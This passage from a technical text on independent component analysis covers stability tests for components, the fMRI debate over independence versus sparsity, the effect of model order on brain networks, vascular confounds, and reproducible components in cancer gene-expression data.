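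The analyst first chooses how many times to run ICA and whether each run gets new starting weights, a new bootstrap sample or both. Icasso then pools the components from all the runs and computes the absolute correlation between every pair. Next it groups similar components. Each one begins as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average correlation until it reaches the number the analyst wants, which by default is the number of dimensions in the data. Finally, it scores each cluster:

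I_q = (mean correlation inside the cluster) − (mean correlation with all components outside it)

A component that returns unchanged in every run and has no correlation with any other scores 1.

Suppose three runs each return three components, a, b and c. Component a is identical in all three runs, so its score is 1. The table gives invented correlations for component b, with the run as a subscript. All correlations between b and a are zero.

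| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| b₂ | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| b₃ | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0 |

The mean inside the b cluster is 0.92. The mean outside it, including the nine zeros for a, is 0.15, so b scores 0.77. If c varies in the same way, it gets the same score.

The score depends partly on how many components each run returns. If each run had returned 20 components, with the extra 17 unrelated to b, the outside mean would have fallen to about 0.02 and b would have scored about 0.9 without being any more stable. The inside mean also includes each component's correlation of 1 with itself, so a component that appeared in only one run can score close to 1. The analyst should therefore check that a cluster has a member from nearly every run.

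Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on two minutes of recordings of the brain's magnetic field. They reduced 122 channels to 20 dimensions with PCA and ran ICA 15 times, which gave 300 components to cluster. Two components from the muscles used in biting ranked fifth and sixth, just below a stable component that nobody could explain. Although the muscle components had a known physical cause, they were less stable than the unexplained one in repeated experiments, especially when Himberg and Hyvärinen replaced kurtosis with another measure of non-Gaussianity.

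The number of clusters was uncertain. One statistical index gave 9, another 12 and a third 21, while two more always gave 2. Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user. Analysts of gene data have used the same kind of stability score to choose the model order.

### Stable planes with arbitrary axes

Components b and c are more stable than their scores suggest. The correlations of b₁ with b₃ and c₃ are 0.77 and 0.64, and their squares add up to 1, so b₁ is an exact combination of b₃ and c₃. The same holds for the other runs. Components b and c stayed in the same plane throughout but rotated within it by 20 degrees from one run to the next.

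This can happen when no rotation of the axes gives more independent components than any other. Two Gaussian sources are one case. Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2009), in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons*, give another, a sine wave and a cosine wave of the same frequency. Turning the axes by an angle θ gives

sin t cos θ + cos t sin θ = sin(t + θ)

which is the same wave shifted in time. Every angle produces another pair of waves just like the first. A rotating electrical dipole like the mother's heart can produce signals of this kind, which is one reason to treat all the components from one heart as a group.

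In 2002, Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues published a resampling method that looks for stable groups of components as well as stable single ones. They applied it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity and the brain's magnetic field. If a group is stable but its members are not, the data support a claim about the group's combined activity. The time course of an individual member depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so an analyst cannot use the decomposition to find that member's source.

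Rerunning the algorithm from new starting weights may not show that an axis is arbitrary. In a finite recording of two Gaussian sources, chance makes kurtosis slightly higher at some angle, and every run can find that same peak. Bootstrap samples shift the peak only to a limited extent, because they all come from one recording. In a new recording of the same two sources, the peak could be at any angle.

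### Comparing two halves of a recording

Statisticians often recommend 1,000 bootstrap samples, which can take a very long time with a slow ICA algorithm. Groppe and colleagues proposed a test that needs only three runs, one on the full recording and one on each half. They put odd-numbered trials of each experimental condition in one half and even-numbered trials in the other, because people become less alert during an experiment and a split into first and second halves would compare different states of the brain.

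They match components by their scalp maps, then require both the map and the time course to agree. One can be stable without the other. In an example they analysed with Icasso, a cluster of components from blinks and eye muscles had a stable map but an unstable time course. For noise at a single electrode, it was the other way round.

It is hard to decide how similar two components must be to count as the same. Groppe and colleagues first compared each pair of scalp maps with 4,000 randomly shuffled versions. They tried this on 64 components from a single ICA run, where no two should match, but about 6 per cent of the pairs were more alike than all their shuffled versions, over 200 times the rate the test should allow. They therefore based their threshold on real components, pooling 196,608 pairs from the recordings of 16 people. Nearly all of these pairs were unrelated components, and they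 set the threshold so that only the most similar 1 in 64 pairs would pass.

In the first participant, 33 of the 64 components passed. Component 7 failed, although its map looked like that of a single dipole and it contributed a lot to the recording. Neither half contained a match. Each half contained a component that resembled part of the map, but those two components had very different time courses. An analyst who relied on the map's shape would probably have kept component 7.

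By a somewhat looser criterion, the split-half test identified almost as many reliable components per person (44) as 1,000 bootstrap samples did (45). Groppe and colleagues expect a larger difference for short or noisy recordings. Some components that failed the split-half test had a good match in only one half, perhaps because there was too little data to find them in both.

The test also helped improve the analysis. In one 30-channel recording, only 9 components passed after the usual preparation, which subtracts the average voltage of the tenth of a second before each stimulus. When Groppe and colleagues subtracted the average of the whole one-second segment instead, 25 passed. They do not claim that stability guarantees a successful decomposition. They also note that nobody had tried any of these tests on realistic simulated EEG, so their error rates were unknown.

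### Adding a physical test

In *RELICA*, Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014) combined stability with the dipole test. They ran ICA on 150 bootstrap samples of each recording, grouped the components as Icasso does and scored the clusters with the same index. They also measured how well a single dipole fitted the scalp maps in each cluster. They discarded any run with two components in the same cluster, because the algorithm had probably failed to converge.

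In recordings from 14 people, many brain and eye components were stable, but so were components from electrical line noise. A component that is both stable and dipole-like is a good candidate for a distinct source. Artoni and colleagues give three explanations for a component that is stable but not dipole-like: it may come from something of no interest, such as line noise, it may belong to a group of dependent components, or it may be a mixture of sources that ICA failed to separate. Such a mixture is stable because ICA fails in the same way in every bootstrap sample.

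### The last 1 per cent of the variance

Analysts often use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before they run ICA. In *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by principal component analysis*, Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018) found that this made the components less stable, even though it leaves fewer rotation angles to estimate. They used the same 14 recordings, which had about 70 channels each.

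On average, 8 principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and 21 for 99 per cent. The median stability score was 90 per cent without PCA, but 76 per cent when PCA kept 95 per cent of the variance. The average number of dipole-like components fell from 30 to 10. Even discarding only 1 per cent of the variance lowered stability significantly, and reduced the number of people in whom a well-known rhythm from the front of the brain appeared as a component from 11 to 6.

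Discarding even a little variance can matter. In the two-microphone example, an analyst who kept only the first principal component, with about 95 per cent of the variance, would have one signal, and no algorithm could separate two speakers from it. In EEG, too, PCA reduces the number of signals without reducing the number of sources. The components that disappear need not be weak. In one person, a component that accounted for more than 6 per cent of the variance was present when Artoni and colleagues kept 99 per cent of the variance but absent when they kept 95 per cent.

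Part of the fall in stability may come from the test itself. Artoni and colleagues suggest that PCA gives ICA a somewhat different selection of the data in each bootstrap sample, which adds variation. Their recordings were also long, and they accept that PCA might help with very short ones, where ICA tends to produce false spikes and bumps, though they think using fewer channels may be better.

### Matches between people

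A component that is stable within one recording may not appear in other people. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) developed a test for this in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*. It suits functional MRI (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, because ICA usually returns spatial maps for fMRI data. The analyst runs ICA separately on each person's data and looks for maps that are more similar across people than expected by chance.

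The null hypothesis is that maps from different people have only chance similarities, either because ICA failed or because the people's brains have no patterns in common. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar model a failure of ICA as correct whitening followed by a completely random rotation. They also have to allow for the smoothness of brain maps, because two unrelated smooth maps often overlap by accident. They capture this with a single number, the effective dimension:

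ñ = 1 / (mean of r² over all pairs of components from different people)

Here r is the correlation between two maps. Random rotations do not change the sum of the squared correlations, so the analyst can calculate ñ from the ICA results without simulating rotations. Under the null hypothesis, r² approximately follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (ñ − 1)/2, which gives the probability of a given correlation arising by chance.

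If ten people have 48 components each and the mean of r² is 0.005, ñ is 200. The test looks for each component's best match in each other person, which makes 2,160 comparisons. The correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to keep the risk of even one false match below 5 per cent. Two maps that just pass share only about 12 per cent of their variance, so a significant match can still be weak.

The method starts a cluster from a matching pair of components, then adds components from other people. The stricter of the two rules tried on real data requires a new component to match every member already in the cluster. In simulations with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, the rate of false clusters stayed near or below that level in most cases but rose to 15 per cent with heavy-tailed noise.

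Hyvärinen and Ramkumar applied the test to ten volunteers who had rested in the scanner for ten minutes. With the stricter rule, 149 of the 480 components formed 36 clusters. Some clusters resembled known networks, including areas involved in movement and hearing, but hardly any included components from more than half of the volunteers. The other components may still be real, because people's brains differ. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suggest that each ICA run finds only some of the components it could have found, so a pattern two people share may appear in only one person's results.

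Hyvärinen, in *ISCTEST*, warns users not to combine that program with Icasso, although using Icasso first to choose stable components might seem a good way to reduce this randomness. The likely reason is that the test assumes one person's components are exactly uncorrelated, which is no longer true when Icasso picks representatives from different runs.

Components can also match across people without coming from the brain. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar report that physiological and technical disturbances sometimes form consistent clusters, and the test does not favour brain activity over these disturbances.

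### Stable components that match no source

All these tests measure how much components vary across repeated runs or resampled data, so they cannot detect an error that is the same every time, however large.

Suppose two brain areas influence each other, and their activities have a correlation of 0.8. If we draw signals as arrows and treat correlation as the cosine of the angle between them, the two sources are 37 degrees apart. FastICA whitens the data first and always returns uncorrelated components, which are 90 degrees apart. At best, each component is 27 degrees from its source, with a correlation of 0.89 with that source and 0.45 with the other one. If the objective has a clear peak at this position, new starting weights and bootstrap samples will lead back to it. A longer recording will make the components more stable, but they will still be 27 degrees from the sources. If the two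 areas influence each other in the same way in everyone, the components can also match across people.

This limits what one can conclude from an earlier result by Meinecke and colleagues. In *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections* (2001), they showed experimentally that variation between resampled runs was strongly correlated with separation error. One can expect that correlation when the error comes from limited data, but not when it comes from sources that violate the model. They also proposed using the method to mark components with an actual physical meaning, but that requires evidence beyond resampling.

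Passing a second test as well as a stability test does not always show that a component is real. RELICA tests whether components are stable under the bootstrap and whether they look like dipoles. Sphering has no random start and gives a unique answer for a given recording, and with plenty of data its components would be stable under the bootstrap. Most of them also look like dipoles whatever the sources are, so many would pass both tests.

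An analyst can detect some consistent errors by changing the algorithm as well as the data, because a component that depends on one objective may change under another. The two correlated brain areas would remain a problem, because every method that whitens the data and then rotates it returns uncorrelated components. Infomax allows correlated components, but it still makes them as independent as possible, and these two sources are not independent.

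## Functional MRI: the choice of objective and the number of components

An error that appears in every run may come from the quantity the algorithm maximises or from a setting the analyst chose. Researchers who apply ICA to functional MRI have argued about both. An fMRI scanner takes an image of the brain every second or two. Each image contains many thousands of small volumes called voxels, and the signal in each depends on how much oxygen the blood there carries. More oxygen-rich blood flows to active nerve cells, so the signal is a delayed and blurred trace of their activity.

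Each component of a scan has a map, which gives its strength in every voxel, and a time course. EEG analysts look for components with independent time courses. Most fMRI analysts use spatial ICA to look for components with independent maps, whose time courses may be correlated. They do this mainly because measuring independence takes many samples, and a scan has far more voxels than time points.

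### What independent maps would look like

Suppose a brain has 10,000 voxels, and one network occupies 1,500 of them and another 2,000. The second network takes up 20 per cent of the brain, so the maps are independent only if it also takes up 20 per cent of the first network, which is 300 voxels. If the networks share no voxels, the maps are dependent, because a voxel in one network cannot be in the other.

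Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, point out that there is no physical reason for patterns of brain activity to be spatially independent. The anatomical argument for applying ICA to EEG does not help here, because it concerns when patches of cortex are active, not how much networks overlap in space.

Early fMRI papers justified ICA more loosely, on the grounds that maps with small, separate active areas are always nearly independent. If two networks occupy only 400 and 500 of 10,000 voxels, for example, independence requires an overlap of 20 voxels, and no overlap is a very small departure from that. Daubechies and colleagues asked whether ICA algorithms succeed on such maps because the maps are nearly independent or because they are sparse, with few active voxels.

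The first test used scans in which the maps overlap heavily. Volunteers had looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes, which evoke different patterns of activity in the same part of the temporal lobe. The two most popular algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, failed to separate the categories. Each returned a single component that followed the alternation between pictures and rest.

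Daubechies and colleagues then joined the blocks of each category into a single recording and ran ICA on each recording. Maps from half of the data now identified the category in the other half with 89 per cent accuracy for Infomax and 82 per cent for FastICA, compared with 96 per cent for a conventional analysis. The algorithms could thus capture fine detail in maps that are surely not independent. But the researchers had already separated the categories, using their knowledge of which pictures were on the screen.

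### Overlapping boxes

To control independence and sparsity directly, Daubechies and colleagues simulated two maps of 100 by 100 voxels. Each had a rectangular box of active voxels, with values averaging 2, on a background averaging −1. The boxes covered 15 and 20 per cent of the map area. In some simulations the active values varied as much as the background ones, and in others half as much. The algorithms' task was to recover the two maps from two weighted sums of them.

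| Overlap of the boxes | Spread of active values | Maps independent? | Result for Infomax and FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 voxels | Wide | Yes | Both succeed |
| 300 voxels | Narrow | Yes | Both fail |
| None | Wide | No | Both succeed |
| None | Narrow | No | Both succeed |

With narrowly spread values, both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones. A slower ICA algorithm that learns the shape of each distribution behaved more as the theory predicts. It separated the independent maps and did less well on the dependent ones.

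Daubechies and colleagues also moved one box in small steps and repeated the test with smaller and larger boxes. When the boxes covered only 4 and 5 per cent of the picture, both algorithms separated them at every position, even when they overlapped heavily. With medium boxes and large ones covering about half the picture, FastICA did best at the position where the maps were independent, and Infomax succeeded only when the boxes hardly overlapped. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that sparsity affects success much more than independence does, and that researchers should design fMRI algorithms to look for sparse components.

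### The distribution of values in a map

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that changing the size of a box also changes the distribution of values in the whole map, which is a mixture of background and active values. For medium and large boxes, this distribution has two humps, and its excess kurtosis is near zero, as a Gaussian's is. The version of FastICA in the experiment relies on kurtosis, and standard Infomax is designed for distributions with a single peak and heavy tails, so neither was suited to these signals.

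The two simulations with an overlap of 300 voxels support this explanation. Their boxes had the same sizes and positions, so kurtosis can explain the different results, but sparsity and independence cannot. The distributions that Daubechies and colleagues used give the two maps an excess kurtosis of about 0.8 and 0.6 when the active values are widely spread, but only about 0.2 and 0.1 when they are narrowly spread.

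Calhoun and colleagues repeated the simulation with narrowly spread values and maps that were independent at every box size. They added a box chosen to give the highest possible kurtosis. By the same calculation, this box covers about 95 per cent of the picture. They also added two algorithms, a version of Infomax for distributions with light tails and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many shapes of distribution. The table gives the average Amari index over 100 sets of maps, each with its own random mixing matrix. Calhoun and colleagues count an index below 0.1 as good.

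| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | FastICA | Standard Infomax | Light-tailed Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

FastICA and standard Infomax did best with the very large boxes, where almost every voxel is active. These maps are the least sparse by the definition that Daubechies and colleagues used. Calhoun and colleagues take this as direct evidence against the claim that the two algorithms select for sparsity.

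This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ICA subtracts the average from each map and ignores its sign. It therefore treats a small inactive patch in an active map much like a small active patch in an inactive one, since a few voxels stand out from the rest in both. Calhoun and colleagues also show that the sparsity of a map depends on which value counts as zero. The large boxes are better evidence for their claim. About half of the voxels are active, so the maps are not sparse by either measure, yet ICA-EBM and the light-tailed Infomax separated them almost perfectly.

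One of the original results remains unexplained. When Daubechies and colleagues moved the medium boxes apart, each map kept the near-Gaussian distribution that had made both algorithms fail, yet both succeeded. Calhoun and colleagues tested only independent maps, so their simulations do not address this case. They say specialists already knew that ICA can separate some sources that are not strictly independent.

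The two groups also disagreed about a cloud of points in which each point lies mostly along one of two slanted directions. Daubechies and colleagues described the two components as Gaussian. ICA cannot separate independent Gaussian sources, so they attributed its success on this example to sparsity. But each source takes some of its values from a wide Gaussian and the rest from one a tenth as wide, which gives it a sharp peak and heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues measured an excess kurtosis of more than 3 for both sources. The original paper was wrong on this point, although the sources are indeed dependent, because whenever one takes a value from its wide Gaussian, the other takes a value from its narrow one.

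### Flashing wedges in the scanner

Daubechies and colleagues also tested their claim on real scans. Three people watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disc. Because the visual cortex preserves the layout of the visual field, the overlap of the wedges on the screen controls the overlap of the active areas in the brain. A 40-degree overlap makes the maps independent within the area that responds to the disc, because the overlap is a third of each wedge and each wedge is a third of the disc. In separate runs, each wedge appeared alone, which provided ground truth for its map.

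When ICA analysed only the area that responds to the disc, it did barely better with the 40-degree overlap than with other overlaps. It should have done best with that overlap if independence were decisive. In most cases the components matched the ground truth better when ICA analysed a larger region, up to the whole brain. Daubechies and colleagues attributed this to sparsity, because the active patches make up a smaller share of a larger region.

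Enlarging the region also changes the kurtosis, as changing the size of the box does. If voxels are simply on or off, a map that covers a third of the region has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, while one that covers 5 per cent has an excess kurtosis of about 15. Standard Infomax assumes heavy tails, so the change in kurtosis alone should improve its results. Infomax did improve slightly more than FastICA. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from sparsity or from a better match with the algorithm's assumptions.

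For heavy-tailed maps, the two objectives nearly coincide. Daubechies and colleagues note that Infomax and FastICA work well for distributions proportional to exp(−α|u|^γ), where γ is not 2. When γ = 1, this is the Laplacian distribution, and maximising the probability of u means minimising α|u|, the absolute-value penalty used in sparse coding.

The simulations by Calhoun and colleagues show that ICA does not need sparse sources if it assumes the right kind of distribution. But it is still true that nothing in physiology makes brain networks spatially independent. The success of Infomax or FastICA does not show that the networks are independent, because both algorithms also separate some dependent maps. Calhoun and colleagues recommend more flexible algorithms, such as ICA-EBM, for fMRI. Daubechies and colleagues had reported that their own flexible algorithm performed poorly on fMRI data.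 Calhoun and colleagues object that this report came without evidence, and they cite successful uses of other algorithms.

### From one motor component to eight

The analyst also has to choose how many components ICA returns, a number called the model order. In group studies, researchers usually join all participants' scans end to end and decompose them together. *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* explains that the model order then sets the spatial scale of the components. A low order gives networks that extend across the whole brain, while a high order gives single regions a few centimetres wide or less.

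Abou-Elseoud, Starck and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of model order selection in group PICA*, measured this effect in 55 healthy people resting in the scanner. They varied the model order from 10 to 200 and ran the decomposition 100 times with Icasso, which groups components that recur. At order 10, the visual component and the component for the default mode network (a set of regions most active when a person has no particular task) each combined several areas with separate functions. Both split into several components at higher orders.

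According to *The effect of model order selection in group PICA*, extracting up to 20 components gives a general picture of the large brain networks. Separate components for the striatum, deep in the brain, and for the two main areas that process touch appeared only when ICA extracted more. With 30 to 40 components, some overlapped in space, and with about 60 to 80 the division was more detailed. Above 100, the components became less repeatable.

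*Group-ICA model order highlights patterns of functional brain connectivity* (2011), from the same group, shows how a network divides as the model order increases. The group scanned 45 people with seasonal depression and 45 healthy people. At order 20, a single component covered the areas that control movement, the neighbouring areas for touch and the auditory cortex. This territory split into five components at order 40, eight at order 70 and eleven at order 150. The visual areas went from one component at order 20 to ten at order 70 and sixteen at order 150. The pieces were typically left and right, front and back, or upper and lower parts of the larger network.

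An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the left and right hand areas of the motor cortex have signals with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. PCA describes them with a shared signal, which has a variance of 1.9, and a difference signal, which has a variance of 0.1. The group in Finland used PCA to reduce the scans to as many dimensions as they wanted components. With few components, that step discards the difference signal, and ICA can return only one map containing both hands. With more components, PCA keeps the difference signal, and ICA returns a separate map for each hand because a map with one small patch has heavier tails than a map with two.

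Both decompositions describe the data correctly. The hands act together most of the time and separately to a small extent. So the split does not mean that the lower-order component was false, or that the brain contains two networks rather than one.

### A hierarchy or an effect of the setting

Many researchers interpret the splitting as evidence that the brain has a hierarchy of networks within networks, which different model orders reveal level by level. The 2011 study cites agreement with methods other than ICA. For example, Meunier and colleagues grouped brain regions by the strength of their connections and found eight large modules that divided into 57 smaller ones, much as components split when the model order increases. This agreement is only partial evidence, because an algorithm that searches for modules within modules will tend to find them in any data where correlation falls off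 gradually.

The numbers of components suggest a less interesting explanation. After each decomposition, the group in Finland decided which components were brain networks and which were noise or disturbances.

| Model order | Components classed as networks | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 40 | 27 | 68% |
| 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 70 | 47 | 67% |
| 80 | 54 | 68% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
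| 120 | 81 | 68% |
| 150 | 95 | 63% |

Whenever the analysts requested 40 or more components, about two-thirds of them counted as networks, so the number of networks rose almost in proportion to the number of components requested. If the brain had a fixed number of networks that ICA could find, the count should have levelled off once the analysts requested more components than that.

The networks found at different model orders (numbers of components) do not nest neatly either. *Group-ICA model order highlights patterns of functional brain connectivity* describes each order as a unique solution, whose networks usually do not cover exactly the same regions as those at the next order. The choice of order also affects medical conclusions. The volume of brain in which patients differed from healthy people was largest at order 70, and some networks that differed between the groups at orders 100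 and 120 had counterparts at order 150 that did not.

The group suggests that 70 may be the best order for finding such differences, but a larger difference is not necessarily more likely to be real. They corrected for the number of voxels tested within each network, but not for the number of networks. With a 5 per cent risk of a false result in each network, we would expect two or three false results among the 47 networks at order 70 even if the patients did not differ from healthy people.

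The fall in repeatability above order 100 may reflect the limit of what 55 scans can support rather than the brain's finest level of organisation. In scans of 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project, measurements of cognitive networks kept getting more reliable up to at least 150 components, while those of visual and motor networks benefited only mildly. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the second concerns measurements made with the networks rather than the repeatability of ICA itself. Still, the second result suggests that no single order suits every network.

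The two interpretations are compatible. The brain may be organised at many scales, while the number of components the analyst chooses determines which scale ICA displays. The splitting cannot establish how many networks there are, and the same problem arises when sparse autoencoders split their latents as they grow. Showing that a split follows a real boundary requires other evidence, such as a task that engages one part and not the other. The 2011 study cites a few such cases, including a split between a network for control and one for detecting what is important, but acknowledges that assigning a function to every small network remains difficult.

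### Using several model orders at once

Researchers have tried to choose the number of components by how consistent the results are between runs, but this consistency does not establish how many sources there are. *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data* describes a search from 25 to 110 components in steps of 5, with 300 runs of ICA-EBM at each number. The search measured consistency with the Amari index, comparing runs with each other instead of with a known mixing matrix. Two statistical estimates had averaged about 72 and 77 components, and the final analysis of 91 people used 100.

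Other studies use several numbers of components instead of looking for a single best one. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* calls the number of components "an analytic choice" and reports decompositions with 15, 40 and 100 components, partly to check whether the conclusions depend on that choice. A difference between men and women that appears in all three decompositions is less likely to be a product of one setting.

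Another approach combines components from many orders into one standard set. Researchers pooled resting scans of more than 100,000 people, selected about 58,000 of sufficient quality and ran ICA at several orders on subsets of them. They kept the components that recurred reliably and found them again in the scans they had rejected for poor quality. This is strong evidence of reproducibility because the rejected scans came from different sessions and had more disturbances, although the researchers used the same method on both groups.

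Spatially constrained ICA can then use such a set as a template, estimating components for each new person that are independent but also resemble the template maps. In *Multi-model order spatially constrained ICA*, Meng, Iraji and colleagues applied this at several orders to scans of people with schizophrenia, where studies have often disagreed. They report highly replicable differences between patients and healthy people. The constraint makes it easier to compare the same network across people, but a close match between their maps is then no longer independent evidence that the network exists. The replicated group differences are more informative because the template does not contain them.

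### Networks at rest and during tasks

Resting networks can be checked against experiments in which people performed tasks. The BrainMap database lists the coordinates of the brain areas that each task activated in published experiments. Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest*, ran ICA on maps built from these coordinates and, separately, on scans of people at rest. According to *Automated regional behavioral analysis for human brain images*, the resting data came from 36 people and the model order was 20. Ten of the resting components corresponded closely to components from the task database.

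This is a much stronger test than comparing two groups of resting people. The task data came from other people in many laboratories, and had a list of experiments in place of a time course. Two areas end up in the same component if the same experiments tend to activate both. The match therefore indicates that people also use together the areas whose signals rise and fall together at rest. It also allowed Smith and colleagues to attach functions to the ten networks by looking up which tasks activated them, instead of relying on what a map looked like.

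The match does not show how many networks there are, because both decompositions used the same number of components. In *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013) used the task database to look for a preferred number. They decomposed 8,637 experiments into 20 to 200 components, in steps of 10. For each number, they measured how strongly every component was associated with 125 kinds of task and behaviour, such as emotion or vision. They then arranged the tasks and behaviours in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and scored how faithfully the tree reproduced the original similarities, with 1 being a perfect score.

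Orders 70 and 20 scored highest, at 0.520 and 0.512, against an average of 0.473. Ray and colleagues recommend 20 for large networks and 70 for their subdivisions. The scores support these orders without relying on the stability of ICA, but the support is only modest, because the lowest score was 0.438 and order 50, which lies between the two, was among the worst. The score measures how well behaviours fit into a tree, and a component can raise it without matching a single process in the brain.

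Other measurements changed smoothly as the order rose. The average component shrank along an almost perfect logarithmic curve, and its average strength rose nearly in a straight line. Neither curve has an obvious break at 20 or 70 that would mark a natural level of organisation.

### Network-like patterns from blood vessels

fMRI measures the same kind of blood signal during tasks and rest. Blood flow in the brain responds to nerve cell activity, but also to heart rate and to carbon dioxide, which rises when a person breathes less. Researchers long assumed that heart rate and carbon dioxide affected the signal either equally across the whole brain or only near large veins, which would make their effects easy to recognise from their maps.

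Bright and colleagues (2020), in *Vascular physiology drives functional brain networks*, tested whether blood vessels can produce patterns that look like networks. Ten people did a memory task and watched a flashing checkerboard while they inhaled extra carbon dioxide at certain times. The task, the checkerboard and the carbon dioxide followed different schedules, so the researchers could tell their effects apart. ICA returned two components with very similar maps for each of the default mode network, the visual areas and a network active during the task. In each pair, one component's time course followed the task or the checkerboard, and the other's followed the carbon dioxide.

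In later scans of eight of the same people, without added carbon dioxide, ICA did not reliably find the pairs. But when Bright and colleagues applied the maps from the first experiment to these scans, the time courses they extracted differed in the same way as before. Maps that overlap this much are hard for spatial ICA to separate, so in an ordinary scan a single component may well contain both neural and vascular activity.

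Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Resting-state "physiological networks"*, reached a similar conclusion using data from the Human Connectome Project. They found that different parts of the brain respond differently to slow changes in breathing and heart rate. They used recordings of breathing and heart rate to generate artificial scans that contained only these responses. These scans yielded networks that strongly resembled familiar resting-state networks. Subtracting one average signal from the whole brain could not remove the effect in real scans, because the responses varied by region.

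Neither experiment shows that resting networks are merely vascular. Chen and colleagues showed that breathing and heart rate can produce such patterns on their own, but not that they produce all of them. Some of the responses may also involve nerve cells, because a drowsy person's breathing and brain activity change together. Bright and colleagues suggest that the vessels serving a network may act together to support its nerve cells. A vascular component would then have a real source, though not the neural one that a neuroscientist would infer from its map.

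Reproducibility does not rule out this mistake. Blood vessels have a broadly similar layout in everyone, so a vascular pattern can recur across people, scanners and laboratories. The match with task maps is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a coordinated vascular response could contribute to the maps in both conditions. A more direct check is to record breathing, heart rate and exhaled carbon dioxide during the scan and calculate how much of each component's time course they explain.

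## Gene expression: components that recur across datasets and match known regulators

A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and the gene's expression is the amount of that RNA. Microarrays and RNA sequencing measure the expression of thousands of genes in a sample at once. The resulting profile mixes the effects of many processes, such as a shortage of iron or a burst of cell division, each of which can raise or lower the expression of many genes. For some bacteria, experiments have shown which proteins control which genes. Researchers can therefore compare components with a list of known causes, which nobody has for brain networks.

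ICA models the expression of gene g in sample j as a sum:

x(g, j) = w₁(g)a₁(j) + w₂(g)a₂(j) + …

Each component has a weight w for every gene, and its activity a is how strongly it contributes to a sample. Analysts usually take logarithms of the measurements first. If one process doubles a gene's expression and another quadruples it, the two together may multiply it by eight, which in base-2 logarithms is 1 + 2 = 3. The effects don't add up this way if either process alone can switch the gene fully on, because the other then has no further effect.

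Most analysts look for components whose weights are independent across genes, and allow the components' activities to be correlated, because a dataset covers thousands of genes but often only a few hundred samples. This is the counterpart of spatial ICA, which is used on brain scans for a similar reason.

### How many components a tumour dataset supports

Nobody has a complete list of the processes that shape gene expression in a tumour, so cancer researchers have relied mainly on stability and reproducibility to judge whether components are real. In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (2017), Kairov, Cantini and colleagues analysed 37 cancer datasets with 13,027 expression profiles. They tried extracting between 2 and 100 components. For each number, they used PCA to reduce the data to that many dimensions, ran ICA 100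 times, clustered the resulting components and scored each cluster with the index that Icasso uses.

Kairov and colleagues then ranked the components at each order from most to least stable. At low orders, the scores fall steadily down the ranking. At high orders, the fall ends in a long tail of components that score only 0.2 to 0.4. They fitted one straight line to the steep part of these curves and another to the tail, and used the term "most stable transcriptome dimension" for the rank at which the lines cross. It was 29 for METABRIC, the largest breast cancer dataset, and between 15 and 30 for relatively large datasets in general.

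This number marks the point beyond which ICA returns many unstable components, not the number of processes in a tumour. In METABRIC, an inflammation component found in earlier studies appeared reliably only at orders above 38. An immune-cell component appeared at order 4 and split from order 30, much as brain networks do. The pieces matched published lists of genes typical of T cells, B cells and myeloid cells, which biologists had already distinguished by other means. Kairov and colleagues therefore treat their number as a minimum. When ICA returned 100 components, 90 per cent of those already found still had a counterpart.

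To test reproducibility, the group decomposed each of six breast cancer datasets into 100 components and looked for matches across datasets. The more stable components were more likely to recur. Kurtosis and explained variance, two common alternatives for ranking components, did not predict which would recur.

### Components driven by a single gene

Many components that appear at high orders give nearly all their weight to one or a few genes. As with the false spikes in short EEG recordings, the cause is kurtosis. A component that gives all its weight to one gene out of 10,000 has a kurtosis of nearly 10,000. At low orders ICA can't form such components, because the PCA step keeps only the patterns with the most variance, which many genes usually share. As the order rises, PCA also keeps directions in which a single gene stands out.

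Some of these components recur, unlike the EEG spikes. In METABRIC, 98 genes drove components of this kind at order 100, and they overlapped strongly with a published list of genes that are more active in tumours with the oestrogen receptor. Components driven by a few genes linked to breast cancer progression also appeared in several of the six datasets. Kairov and colleagues conclude that at least some are not artifacts of ICA. The recurrence is good evidence that these genes vary between tumours independently of most others, but it doesn't show that they share a programme, because a component with one gene does little more than repeat that gene's measurements.

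### Reciprocal best hits

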